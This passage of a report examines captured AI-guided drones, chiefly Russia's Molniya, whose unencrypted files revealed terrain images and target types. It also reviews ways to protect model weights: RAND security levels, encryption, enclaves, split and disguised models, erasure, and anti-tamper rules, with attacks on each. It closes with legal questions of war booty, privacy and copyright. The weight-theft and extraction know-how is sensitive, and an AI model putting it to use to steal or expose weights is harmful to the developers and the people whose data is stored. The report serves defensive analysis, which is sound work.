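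Iran obtained an American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, in December 2011. Iranian officials said their forces had taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran showed the drone on television almost undamaged. In April 2012, an Iranian general said specialists had decoded its records, and he listed some of its past movements, including repairs in California and a flight over Osama bin Laden's hideout in Pakistan. US defense secretary Leon Panetta doubted that Iran could do this. American newspapers had reported the flights over bin Laden's compound the year before, so that detail was weak evidence that Iran had decoded the records.

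Iran displayed a copy of the RQ-170 in 2014 and said later that year that the copy had flown. Better evidence came in February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israeli officials said the drone's design was based on the RQ-170. Iran had therefore reproduced the shape well enough for a copy to fly, about six years after the capture. There is no public evidence that it reproduced the sensors, the radar-absorbing materials or the encrypted satellite link.

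### Two AI drones known mainly from their parts

Ukraine's Defence Intelligence agency publishes War&Sanctions, a catalog of components from Russian weapons. In June 2025 it added the V2U, a Russian attack drone in use near the city of Sumy. The agency described the drone's "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

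The published evidence was a list of parts. The V2U's computer was a Chinese Leetop A203, built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module that can run AI models on the drone itself. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* also lists a Sony light sensor, a single GPS module and a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. The agency took the single GPS module as a sign that Russia had largely given up on satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams. It presumed that the drone instead navigates by comparing its camera picture with stored photographs of the ground. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the investigators had read those photographs or any other file on the drone.

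A Jetson module would be useful whether the V2U or a person chose the target, so the parts are consistent with either. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that an operator can fly the V2U by video over the mobile network, so a person could choose the target. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports, citing The New York Times, that Russia spent several months testing target selection by the V2U itself. On some flights, however, a person picked the target and the software only steered the drone during the final approach.

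*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes an unnamed Russian drone that flew in groups of up to six. Wings of different colors helped the drones recognize each other. Each reportedly carried a Jetson module, a laser rangefinder and a drive of more than 100 GB, and could choose its targets without operator approval. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in tests, but the institute judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using such drones at scale at the time.

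Stored maps could take up far more of the drone's 100 GB drive than the model's weights do. The 10 MB detector in the earlier capacity example would fill one ten-thousandth of it. Uncompressed color images of the ground at half a meter per pixel need about 12 MB per square kilometer, so the drive could hold more than 8,000 square kilometers of them, enough to cover a strip 100 kilometers wide along the drone's whole 80-kilometer range. No one has published the contents of one of these drives.

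Ukraine found the same Nvidia module that June in a new kind of Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as Flash, published photographs of the wreckage on June 19. According to *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025), the drone had a camera, a jam-resistant antenna and a radio modem that let operators steer it from up to 150 kilometers away. A Telegram channel with military ties concluded from the pictures that Iran, not Russia, had built the drone, and suggested that the module guided its final approach, much like the seeker on a missile.

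Defence Intelligence then examined a Shahed of what it calls the MS series, which Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that the agency found an infrared camera, a Jetson Orin, and American and Iranian parts. This list does not show which objects, if any, the software could recognize.

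Some officials went much further. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, a Ukrainian general named Klochkov calls one version, the MS001, a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. The evidence he lists is all hardware: the Nvidia module, a thermal imager, jam-resistant navigation and programmable chips. Klochkov was also complaining about slow Ukrainian procurement, so he had a reason to stress the threat. He may know things that he can't publish, but a parts list isn't enough to confirm that a drone chooses its own targets.

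### The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone that resembles a model airplane. On July 1, 2026, InternetUA's *"Це поганий знак": "Флеш" виявив нову модифікацію російського дрона "Молнія"* (2026) reported a warning from Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister. He said a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had attacked a Ukrainian facility. He recalled finding the same arrangement in the V2U, which he believed Russia was using to train its neural network.

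Two days later he said that Russia had begun using these drones in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 kilometers from the front. He warned residents that drone detectors no longer protected them, presumably because the detectors rely on radio signals. According to Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, the military would develop countermeasures without publicity.

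On July 6, a Molniya drone flying towards a gas station in the city hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The fullest account of what investigators found is Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, published in the New York Times on August 24, 2026. Kramer interviewed air defense commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and that once it was close it chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

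Commanders first suspected that the drones were choosing their own targets because the drones carried Nvidia Jetson modules but no antennas. Meduza adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. DroneXL notes that a drone without an antenna could be flying to preset coordinates, as older weapons do, but argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson. But a drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures also needs a capable computer, whether or not it chooses its own target. Proof of target selection therefore had to come from the software.

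According to the officials Kramer interviewed, the module was not encrypted, and investigators could examine the terrain images that let the drone follow landmarks and stay on course. They also examined what Kramer calls "coding," which showed the types of target the drone had learned to recognize and attack, such as propane tanks. This is the first public account in which investigators of a captured AI weapon describe its files as well as its parts.

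Some of Russia's test drones had failed to explode and remained largely intact, and officials showed Kramer's reporters debris from two of them. The reporters photographed the Nvidia modules inside and sent the pictures to the company, which confirmed that they showed Jetson Orins. Nvidia said that it sells the module to students and startups and does not sell it in Russia, but that resellers make it widely available.

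The fatal drone is harder to assess. It exploded on impact, and Meduza notes that its wreckage does not appear in the article. Kramer attributes the unencrypted files to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack," without describing that chip's condition. If the investigators read an intact drone's files instead, the conclusion about propane tanks would still hold as long as both drones ran the same software, which they may not have during a series of tests. According to DroneXL, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defenses, told the Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes to fix them.

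Later articles made the findings sound more definite. DroneXL describes readable code "showing a propane-tank classifier" as proof of what the hardware was doing, but Kramer mentions no classifier and gives propane tanks as an example of the listed targets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says investigators read modules from both the attack and the intact test drones. That may be correct, but Kramer refers to a single chip. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), published in November, generalizes the examples to "petrol station infrastructure." All three articles credit the Times and the same Ukrainian officials, so they do not independently confirm the findings.

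### Companion files and weights in the Molniya

The table separates the findings by where the investigators could have obtained them.

| Finding | Where it came from | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator | The equipment | Officials' statements; similar wreckage from before July 6 |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin | The equipment | Reporters' photographs, confirmed by Nvidia |
| Images of the terrain | Companion files | Officials' statements |
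| Types of target to attack | Companion files | Officials' statements |
| Training "in virtual reality" | Unknown | One expert's statement |
| Propane tanks as the probable target in the fatal strike | Inference from the target types and the flight | Experts' and officials' statements |

The terrain images are companion files. A drone that navigates by landmarks has to carry pictures of them, and anyone who can open the files can see those pictures. The images could show where the drone had orders to fly and how recent Russia's pictures of the area were. Officials have not said which areas the images covered.

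The target types almost certainly come from companion files too, because weights contain no names. Investigators could have read the names in a label file or in the targeting code, without running the model.

Kramer does not say whether the investigators found a list of labels or instructions to attack particular objects. A label list may include categories left over from a public detector, often one trained on COCO, a public collection of pictures labeled with 80 everyday categories. Propane tanks are not among them, so a label for propane tanks would at least suggest that Russia had added its own training. An instruction to dive at propane tanks would show directly that the drone was meant to attack them.

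Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects." This is the only public statement about how Russia trained the model, and Kramer does not give the basis for it. Kushnikov might have seen simulated pictures among the files or been describing how such drones are usually made. If he is right, even a perfect method of recovering training data from the weights would yield computer-generated images of gas stations, which would have little intelligence value.

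Investigators didn't need the weights for any of the findings in Kramer's account. By running the model, they could also have measured how reliably it recognized a propane tank, from what height and in what light, and what else it mistook for one. Those measurements would have been useful in a city where, according to CNN figures cited by DroneXL, Russian drones hit gas stations 54 times in the 24 days to July 27. An unencrypted module probably held everything they needed for these tests, since the drone uses the same software to run the model in flight. Ukraine may have run them, but publishing the results would have shown Russia which mistakes to fix.

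People on the ground could also see some of what the files revealed. Local officials told Kramer that the drones had been going after pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centers, but that they did not know why Russia had chosen these targets. The code could confirm that the targeting was deliberate, but it did not show the reason for it.

### The Hornet

By contrast, when Russian forces captured a Hornet, an AI-equipped attack drone, in 2026, they apparently did not obtain the software that makes it work. They took the drone apart but did not get the software, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, which relays a report by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. Swift Beat, an American company linked to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet, which costs an estimated $5,000 to $12,000. Ukraine uses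 it against Russian supply roads up to 150 kilometers behind the front.

The article offers no forensic evidence for the missing software. A drone that finds targets without a continuous radio link has to carry at least some of its software and a model. The crash may have destroyed the storage, or the drone may have erased it. Developers can also encrypt files so that a captor who recovers the storage can't read them. If the Hornet relies partly on Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian operators have reportedly added to some of the drones, some of the software may run elsewhere. Other developers would learn something different about protecting a model from each explanation, but the public account doesn't include enough information to determine which is right.

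It is also unclear how a Ukrainian outlet would know what Russian engineers had failed to recover. Russian military channels have published comments about the Hornet, but an army that had read the files would have good reason to hide it. The article says that Russia has "reverse-engineered the hardware," though the only reported step is taking the drone apart. Learning enough to reproduce a design takes much longer, as it did with the Tu-4.

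The accounts of the Molniya and the Hornet come from different kinds of sources, so they cannot serve as a controlled comparison between an unencrypted drone and a protected one. Ukrainian officials described what they themselves read from the Molniya, while the reports of what the Hornet's captor failed to get come from the press on the side that lost it. Both accounts also suit Ukraine, since the first exposes a Russian weapon and the second reassures Ukraine's American partner. Neither shows how well any particular protection worked.

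### Copying an aircraft and copying a file

The B-29's advantage lay in its metal, engines and instruments, so the Soviet Union needed two years and hundreds of factories to benefit from capturing it. The Molniya's computer, by contrast, is a commercial product that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars, and everything specific to Russia's weapon is in files that take minutes to copy. A captor who can read those files gets the full working product at once, including the weights, but otherwise gets only a cheap airframe and a commercial computer.

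Ukraine also learned from the Molniya faster than earlier captors had learned from American equipment. Beskrestnov reported the first one without an antenna on July 1, and by August 24, less than eight weeks later, officials were publicly describing the contents of its files. About four months after capturing the RQ-170, Iran said it had decoded the drone's flight records. Copying the Sidewinder took about three years, but the RQ-170 is the closer comparison because building a missile is much harder than reading a target list.

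What the captors learned also stayed useful for different lengths of time. The K-13 remained in service for decades, and the EP-3's secrets about signals collection could not simply be changed. Russia can load new weights, maps and targets onto the next batch of Molniyas at any time, and by Minaiev's account it was already correcting the system's mistakes. Weaknesses that an update didn't fix would remain useful to Ukraine, and drones already distributed might keep the old software. But analyzing a wreck quickly matters more for a model that changes every few weeks than it did for a missile design.

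In other respects, captured AI-guided drones resemble captured missiles. Like the original, a Soviet copy of the Sidewinder could not attack from the front, and a copied model keeps its original's blind spots. Having the missile did not give Soviet engineers the next generation of seekers, and a thief with only the weights lacks the training data and experience needed to build a better model. A captor doesn't always want a copy. Ukraine, for example, has its own drone industry and millions of frames of combat footage, so it probably gains more from knowing what a Molniya looks for than from using the model itself.

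The EP-3 is the closest warning for AI, because its crew had half an hour and an axe to destroy its secrets and still left some behind. An attack drone has no crew to destroy its files, and if its warhead fails to explode, the whole computer can survive. Some protections can work without a person, and American anti-tamper rules require them on certain weapons, but according to the officials, the Molniya didn't even have encryption. Ukraine faces the same risk. Its forces have been testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets, former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the Times, according to Meduza. Any that crash there without exploding will end up with Russian investigators.

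### Evidence from governments at war

The best-supported findings about AI drones concern their parts, because journalists can photograph a circuit board and a manufacturer can identify it. Ukraine also uses component lists to press governments and companies to stop the parts from reaching Russia. In August 2026, according to DroneXL, the agency added to its catalog a Jetson Orin from a Russian S-71M missile and gave the module's date of manufacture as March 2025. The missile was the fourth type of Russian weapon found with that module, after the V2U, the Shahed and the Molniya.

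No comparable catalog exists for software. Ukraine has not released the Molniya's files, the names of the target types or a technical report that another laboratory could check. It has shown wrecks to journalists, which supports the claim that the drones carry AI computers but not the claims about what the code contained. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. That is true for anyone outside the Ukrainian government, because the stronger evidence in the code is unpublished.

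Officials also have reasons to shape what they say. Ukraine wants tighter controls on electronics and more support for its own drones, and reports of a weapon that picks out civilians without a human decision strengthen the case for both. Russia has a reason to say nothing about drones it has lost. The account of the Molniya may still be true, and its details are modest and technically plausible. But no neutral investigator has examined the module, and older cases show that assessments can change long after the event. Iran's claims about the RQ-170, for example, became more credible only when Israel shot down a drone that resembled it.

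Secrecy can also make captures look less productive than they are. In 2001 American officials said little about what they had lost with the EP-3, and their full assessment became public only when it leaked 16 years later. Beskrestnov said the search for countermeasures to the Molniya would take place out of public view. If Ukrainian engineers have run its model and mapped its errors, the first reliable account of their findings would, after a similar delay, appear in the early 2040s.

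## Tests of protections, and the security and legal response

Ukrainian officials said the Molniya's computer was unencrypted, and the public record doesn't show what protected the Hornet's software. Most evidence on protections therefore comes from experts' judgments about server security and from laboratory attacks on chips and software. Developers can also limit what a captor will find through their choices before deployment. Regulators and courts have begun to rule on the legal status of weights.

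### RAND's security levels for servers

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the most widely used reference on protecting models on a developer's own servers. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups that include hacking, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, break-ins and bribery. Most have precedents in real attacks on computer systems. The report includes a few others because experts considered them likely or knew of cases that were not public.

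RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies, and collected ratings, from 1 to 5, of how likely a single operation was to succeed by each route. The hypothetical target was an average technology company with basic security. The ratings are informed guesses, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. RAND also points out that the risk grows with repeated attempts. An attack with a 5 percent chance of success has about a 40 percent chance of working at least once in ten independent tries.

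From this work RAND derived five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, logs of who had access |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
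| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

Each level also requires the measures of all the levels below it. Eight of the 38 routes are probably feasible only for a capable state, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

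The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, in which a server processes the weights inside a secure enclave, although they thought the technology was not yet ready for everyday use. They disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work. The limits would greatly slow the theft of a very large model. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need 69 days to copy Kimi K3.1 Pro's 6 TB of weights, but only ten seconds to copy a 10 MB detector.

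RAND wrote its levels for large models that run in data centers. They offer little guidance for a phone or drone that an adversary already has.

### Where the leading developers stand

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

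Anthropic's own statements support the main point, however. According to Faisal, the company said in its August risk report that its current safeguards do not cover skilled insiders, or state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer could stop them. This is stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings, at least about Anthropic, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

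Less is public about the other developers. In an undated commentary, AI Lab Watch noted that Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended protection between SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model can do. It found no details that would make the plan credible.

Outsiders got into these companies' systems in 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. Neither kind of intrusion necessarily exposes weights. Someone who uses a model through another person's account can only query it, and a break-in at a company may not reach the servers that store its models.

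AI developers are hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave better protection of the weights as one of the two main reasons, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a detailed standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it specifically for AI data centers and tried to limit the loss of researchers' productivity.

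### Encryption at rest

A device with encryption at rest stores its files in scrambled form and needs a key to read them. On a modern phone, the key depends partly on the owner's passcode, so a thief can read little of the data on a locked phone that is switched off. Nobody can enter a passcode on an attack drone after launch. Its computer must unlock the weights by itself, so the key has to be on board too.

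The device also has to decrypt the weights before it can run them, which allowed Sun and colleagues to recover many models from phone apps. The key is exposed in memory too, and in 2008 a team led by Princeton researchers showed that keys can remain readable there for a short time after a computer loses power. An army could load a drone's key just before launch and keep it only in memory, where it would disappear soon after the battery failed, but a drone that came down with a working battery would still hold the key.

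Even imperfect encryption would have slowed the people who examined the Molniya. Nvidia's software for the Jetson supports encrypted storage, so Russia could have used it without buying different hardware. Russian engineers may have thought encryption wasn't worth the trouble for a cheap drone in a test campaign, or they may have expected the warhead to destroy the computer.

### Secure enclaves

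An enclave is a better place to store a key, because ordinary software on the device can't read the key there. Some enclaves can also run a model, so the decrypted weights never appear in normal memory.

In 2025, several university teams used physical access to servers with widely used Intel and AMD processors to read data that the processors' enclaves should have kept secret. Some also obtained the keys that an enclave uses to prove to a remote customer that it is genuine. Both manufacturers replied that they do not promise protection against attacks of this kind.

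How much this matters depends on where the chip is. In a guarded data center, an attacker has to reach the machine first, so an enclave still helps against remote hackers, which was much of its appeal to RAND's experts. Someone who captures a drone can work on its chip directly for months, which is the situation the manufacturers exclude. The 2025 tests used server processors, which are designed differently from phone and drone chips, so they are not direct evidence about any particular phone or drone.

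### Splitting a model

Running a whole model inside an enclave can be up to 50 times slower than running it normally, according to a 2024 study by Ziqi Zhang and colleagues. Developers have therefore proposed putting only the sensitive part in the enclave and running the rest on the device's faster graphics processor. Zhang's team tested several such divisions and found them less safe than their designers believed, because an attacker could make up for much of the missing part by combining the exposed part with a similar public model. The team suggested keeping private weights separate from the start of training, because it is hard to tell which parts of a finished model reveal private information.

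A developer can also divide a model between the device and a server. The device computes the first layers and sends the intermediate values to the server, which does the rest. Whoever captures the device gets only some of the weights, and the developer can refuse the device's requests once it knows the device is lost. But the intermediate values can reveal a good deal about the user's picture or text, so some of the privacy of on-device processing is lost. The model also stops working when the connection fails. Armies put models on drones largely because jamming can cut the connection, so this method is unsuitable for the weapons most likely to be captured.

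### Disguised weights

Another protection is to release a working model in a form that hides its original weights. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, examined a prominent scheme of this type, TaylorMLP, which replaces some of the weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of simple terms that approximates a more complicated function. The released model gives practically the same answers but runs up to eight times more slowly, so the developer can let everyone use the slow version and keep the fast one for paying customers.

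TaylorMLP's designers had argued informally that nobody could work backwards to the weights. Yang and colleagues wrote down what such a claim should mean, in the way that cryptographers define the security of a code. For the most basic requirement, let W be the original weights and W* an attacker's reconstruction of them. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

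Pr[‖W* − W‖ ≤ δ] ≤ ε,

where δ is a small tolerance, such as 0.001, and ε is a negligible probability.

They also defined two stricter requirements. Under the first, no attacker can get the released model's answers with less computation than the released model needs. Under the second, an attacker who sees two sets of original weights and one disguised release can't tell which set the release came from. They proved that any scheme that meets either requirement also meets the basic one. The first result holds because an attacker who could recover the weights with little computation could run them at full speed, which would violate the first requirement.

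TaylorMLP failed the basic requirement, because the team recovered the original weights from a released version. Other schemes might do better. But the researchers consider the basic requirement too weak in practice, because an attacker may not need the exact weights. With enough computing power, someone could train a new, faster model on the disguised one's answers. A captor who wanted to know which vehicles a detector misses could run the disguised version unchanged.

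Cryptographic methods offer firmer guarantees. Some can run a model without revealing the weights to the user or the user's data to the developer. Yang and colleagues report that these methods are still orders of magnitude slower and more expensive than ordinary processing, so they cannot be used to run large language models in real time. They would be at least as hard to run on a small drone.

### Erasure on loss

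A device can also destroy its secrets when it detects that it has been lost. If the weights are encrypted, it only needs to erase the key, a few dozen bytes, to make the whole file useless. Phones do something similar when their owners wipe them remotely. The American standard for cryptographic equipment, FIPS 140-3, requires products at its higher levels to erase their keys when someone opens the case.

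The difficulty is knowing when to erase the key. A phone's owner notices the loss and sends a command, but a drone that has crashed behind enemy lines may receive no signal. If the drone relies on its own sensors, a trigger that is too sensitive would disable working drones after a hard landing, and one that is not sensitive enough would miss a soft crash. A crash can also cut the power before the erasure, leaving a key in permanent storage intact. Nobody has published a test of how reliably any attack drone erases itself.

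### Anti-tamper rules

The US military has required protection against this kind of loss for more than two decades. A 2015 Defense Department directive describes anti-tamper work as engineering meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical technology in American weapons, including exported ones. The aims are to slow an enemy's development of countermeasures, stop technology from spreading and keep others from altering the system. The department's definition of critical technology can include software algorithms, so it could plausibly cover a targeting model's weights. Delaying exploitation is more realistic than preventing it, and a year's delay may be enough for a model that the army replaces every few months.

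The rules have been hard to apply. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that program managers struggled to decide which technologies were critical and often treated protection as an extra requirement that raised costs and caused delays, especially when they added it late. The Pentagon keeps its methods and test results secret, so outsiders can't judge how well the protections work. The rules also suit expensive weapons better than cheap ones. A manager can justify a tamper-resistant computer in a million-dollar missile, but in an attack drone at the lower end of the Hornet's price range, it could account for much of the price.

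### Decisions before deployment

All the protections above try to keep a captor from reading the weights. A developer can instead assume that they will fail and limit what the weights contain. If a photograph was never in the training data, no attack can recover it. Differential privacy is a weaker form of the same approach. A developer can also train on simulated pictures, as one Ukrainian expert believed Russia had done for the Molniya. Limiting the weights in these ways usually makes the model less accurate, particularly on rare vehicles.

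Facts that a system needs can be kept in a separate store, such as a database that a language model searches when it needs an answer. The developer can then correct or delete an entry without retraining and check each user's permission before releasing a document, neither of which is possible with facts stored in weights. This helps against capture only if the store is not on the captured device. If it is, a captor who gets past the encryption can read the facts directly, without the doubts about accuracy that come with text extracted from a model. For a device that has to work without a connection, it may be safer to leave the facts out altogether.

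A thief who steals a smaller model gets fewer abilities and a more limited memory. At the rate that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with one billion weights could still memorize about 450 MB. That is enough for tens of thousands of short reports, so using a small model does little to protect a small set of secret documents.

Armies have other reasons to want small models. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) described a Pentagon ambition to run language models locally for specific tasks. An advocate quoted in Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) argued that a model 85 percent as capable that runs on a poor network "beats GPT-5 in a data center you can't reach." He added that data centers are vulnerable too, citing Iran's targeting of an Amazon facility in Bahrain. The startups in that article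 mostly adapt open-source models. If an enemy captured one of these adapted models, only the additional training would be at risk, since anyone can download the base model.

Replacing a model after a loss, as Comiter advised, can make attacks on its weak points less effective, but it can't recover information that has already leaked from the captured weights, such as where a photograph was taken. A developer can limit the damage in advance by giving each device its own encryption key, so that breaking into one drone does not unlock the files on the others.

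### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

The choice between putting secrets in a model's weights and keeping them outside became a public question in March 2026, when MIT Technology Review (2026) reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models such as Claude already answered questions about classified material but did not learn from it. The magazine warned that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves." Its source, a US defense official who spoke on background, expected such training to make the models more accurate at some tasks.

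The other early articles mostly repeat this report and add no independent confirmation. According to The Decoder's account of the report, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only with a security clearance. The Pentagon planned to try the training first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the main danger was inside the Pentagon. According to The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), an AI-written retelling of the magazine's report, Mehta argued that if departments with different clearances share one model, it could reveal an agent's name to people not authorized to know it. Mehta considered a leak to the public internet much less likely, because the government already has systems that keep classified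 work separate.

That argument is convincing for a model that stays on classified servers. The extraction experiments suggest that any one prompt would seldom reveal a name that appears in a single report, but intelligence files repeat names, and repetition raises the risk. A large department would also send the model a great many prompts. A database that checks each reader's clearance avoids this problem, which is a strong reason to let models read secrets instead of training on them. Companies already sell such systems, and one founder told Fortune (2026) that the market for the infrastructure behind secure government AI was probably worth $2 billion.

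A thief who copied the weights could make unlimited attempts to extract information from them and would face no clearance checks. The developers of the most capable models have not reached the level of security that RAND considers necessary against states. The Pentagon would presumably have to classify the weights at the same level as their most sensitive training data, wherever it kept them. It would then struggle to justify putting the same weights on a weapon that an enemy might recover.

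However, a model trained on thousands of radar images may recognize a new launcher, a skill that no database lookup can give it. The case for training on classified data is therefore stronger for skills such as recognizing objects, which the model learns from many examples, than for individual facts, which a database can supply when needed.

The Pentagon has since moved closer to the plan without settling the question. In May, it signed agreements to put models from seven companies on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By September, officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A company can tune a model for military tasks with unclassified material, so those deployments do not show that training on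 secrets has begun.

### Weighing on-device deployment

Putting a model on a device benefits the people who use it. A phone that sorts photographs itself doesn't have to send them to a company, which could lose them, misuse them or hand them to a government. It can also sort them on an airplane or during an outage, and a drone under jamming may have no other way to work. A model in a data center is harder to steal, but its operator holds the data of everyone who uses it, so a single break-in can expose far more people than the capture of one phone.

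Developers lose control of weights that anyone can read off a product, just as they do with published weights, which "cannot be withdrawn," in Anthropic's words. How much this matters depends on the model. Google loses little if someone extracts Gemini Nano. A bank loses more if criminals can study its identity check at leisure, and a hospital that trained a model on its own patients could expose them as well as itself. Developers could often keep most of the benefit of shipping a model in a product by starting from a public model, training it on data whose exposure would do little harm, and leaving the sensitive decisions to a server.

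### Captured models as war booty

The law of war allows an army to keep and study the enemy's military equipment. In the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026), Samuel White, a researcher in military law at UNSW Canberra, concludes that this permission largely extends to AI. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allow an army to seize movable state property that can support military operations, and White sees little reason to treat the software in a lawfully captured weapon differently from its hardware. On that view, Ukraine was as entitled to read a Molniya's files as to dismantle its airframe.

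White finds the law less clear on the reuse of a captured model. An army can retrain the model and install it in an unrelated weapon, whereas a captured tank remains much the same after repairs. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful, but it is uncertain whether a retrained model counts as new. The enemy's own review would help little, because the retrained model would have learned from different data and would operate in different conditions.

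White also argues that capture now transfers knowledge more than property, and that having a model resembles "acquiring institutional experience." This is only partly right, because the weights leave out much of what the developer learned. The evidence better supports White's observation that a weapon may contain only a fraction of the capability when the rest runs in a data center, and that seizing a military server could yield many models without capturing a weapon.

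The essay does not discuss models that a private company owns and licenses to an army. The Hague Regulations treat private property differently from state property, and many military models now come from companies, so this could become a dispute. The law of booty also applies only to armed conflict, so a spy who steals weights in peacetime cannot rely on it.

### Personal data in weights

European privacy law applies to a model if its weights contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about when weights do. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models don't store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was stricter that December. It held in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case.

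Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, or that its answers could reveal such data, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board listed evidence that a developer could offer, including tests of the model's resistance to extraction, membership inference and the reconstruction of training records.

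Under the opinion, whether a model counts as anonymous can depend on who has access to it. The Board noted that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack in unknown ways, and an internal one that only employees can use. A hospital's model might therefore count as anonymous while it stays in the hospital, but not after a thief copies it. If the weights contain personal data, the theft could be a data breach, which an organization must normally report to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it.

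The test is difficult to pass with certainty, because the failure of one extraction method doesn't prove that others would fail. A differential privacy guarantee would be stronger evidence. The opinion will matter little in war, since EU privacy law doesn't cover national security activities.

### Copyright and the contents of weights

Courts have faced a similar question about books, songs and pictures. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against OpenAI. The court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and that storing them in the weights was copying. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics largely intact, and the judges considered the texts too long and complex for this to be coincidence. Researchers use the same reasoning when they require 50 matching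 tokens as evidence of memorization.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that bringing the model into Britain amounted to importing infringing copies of its photographs. The judge accepted that software can be an "infringing copy" but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one, because they didn't store the photographs. Getty obtained permission to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the Munich ruling.

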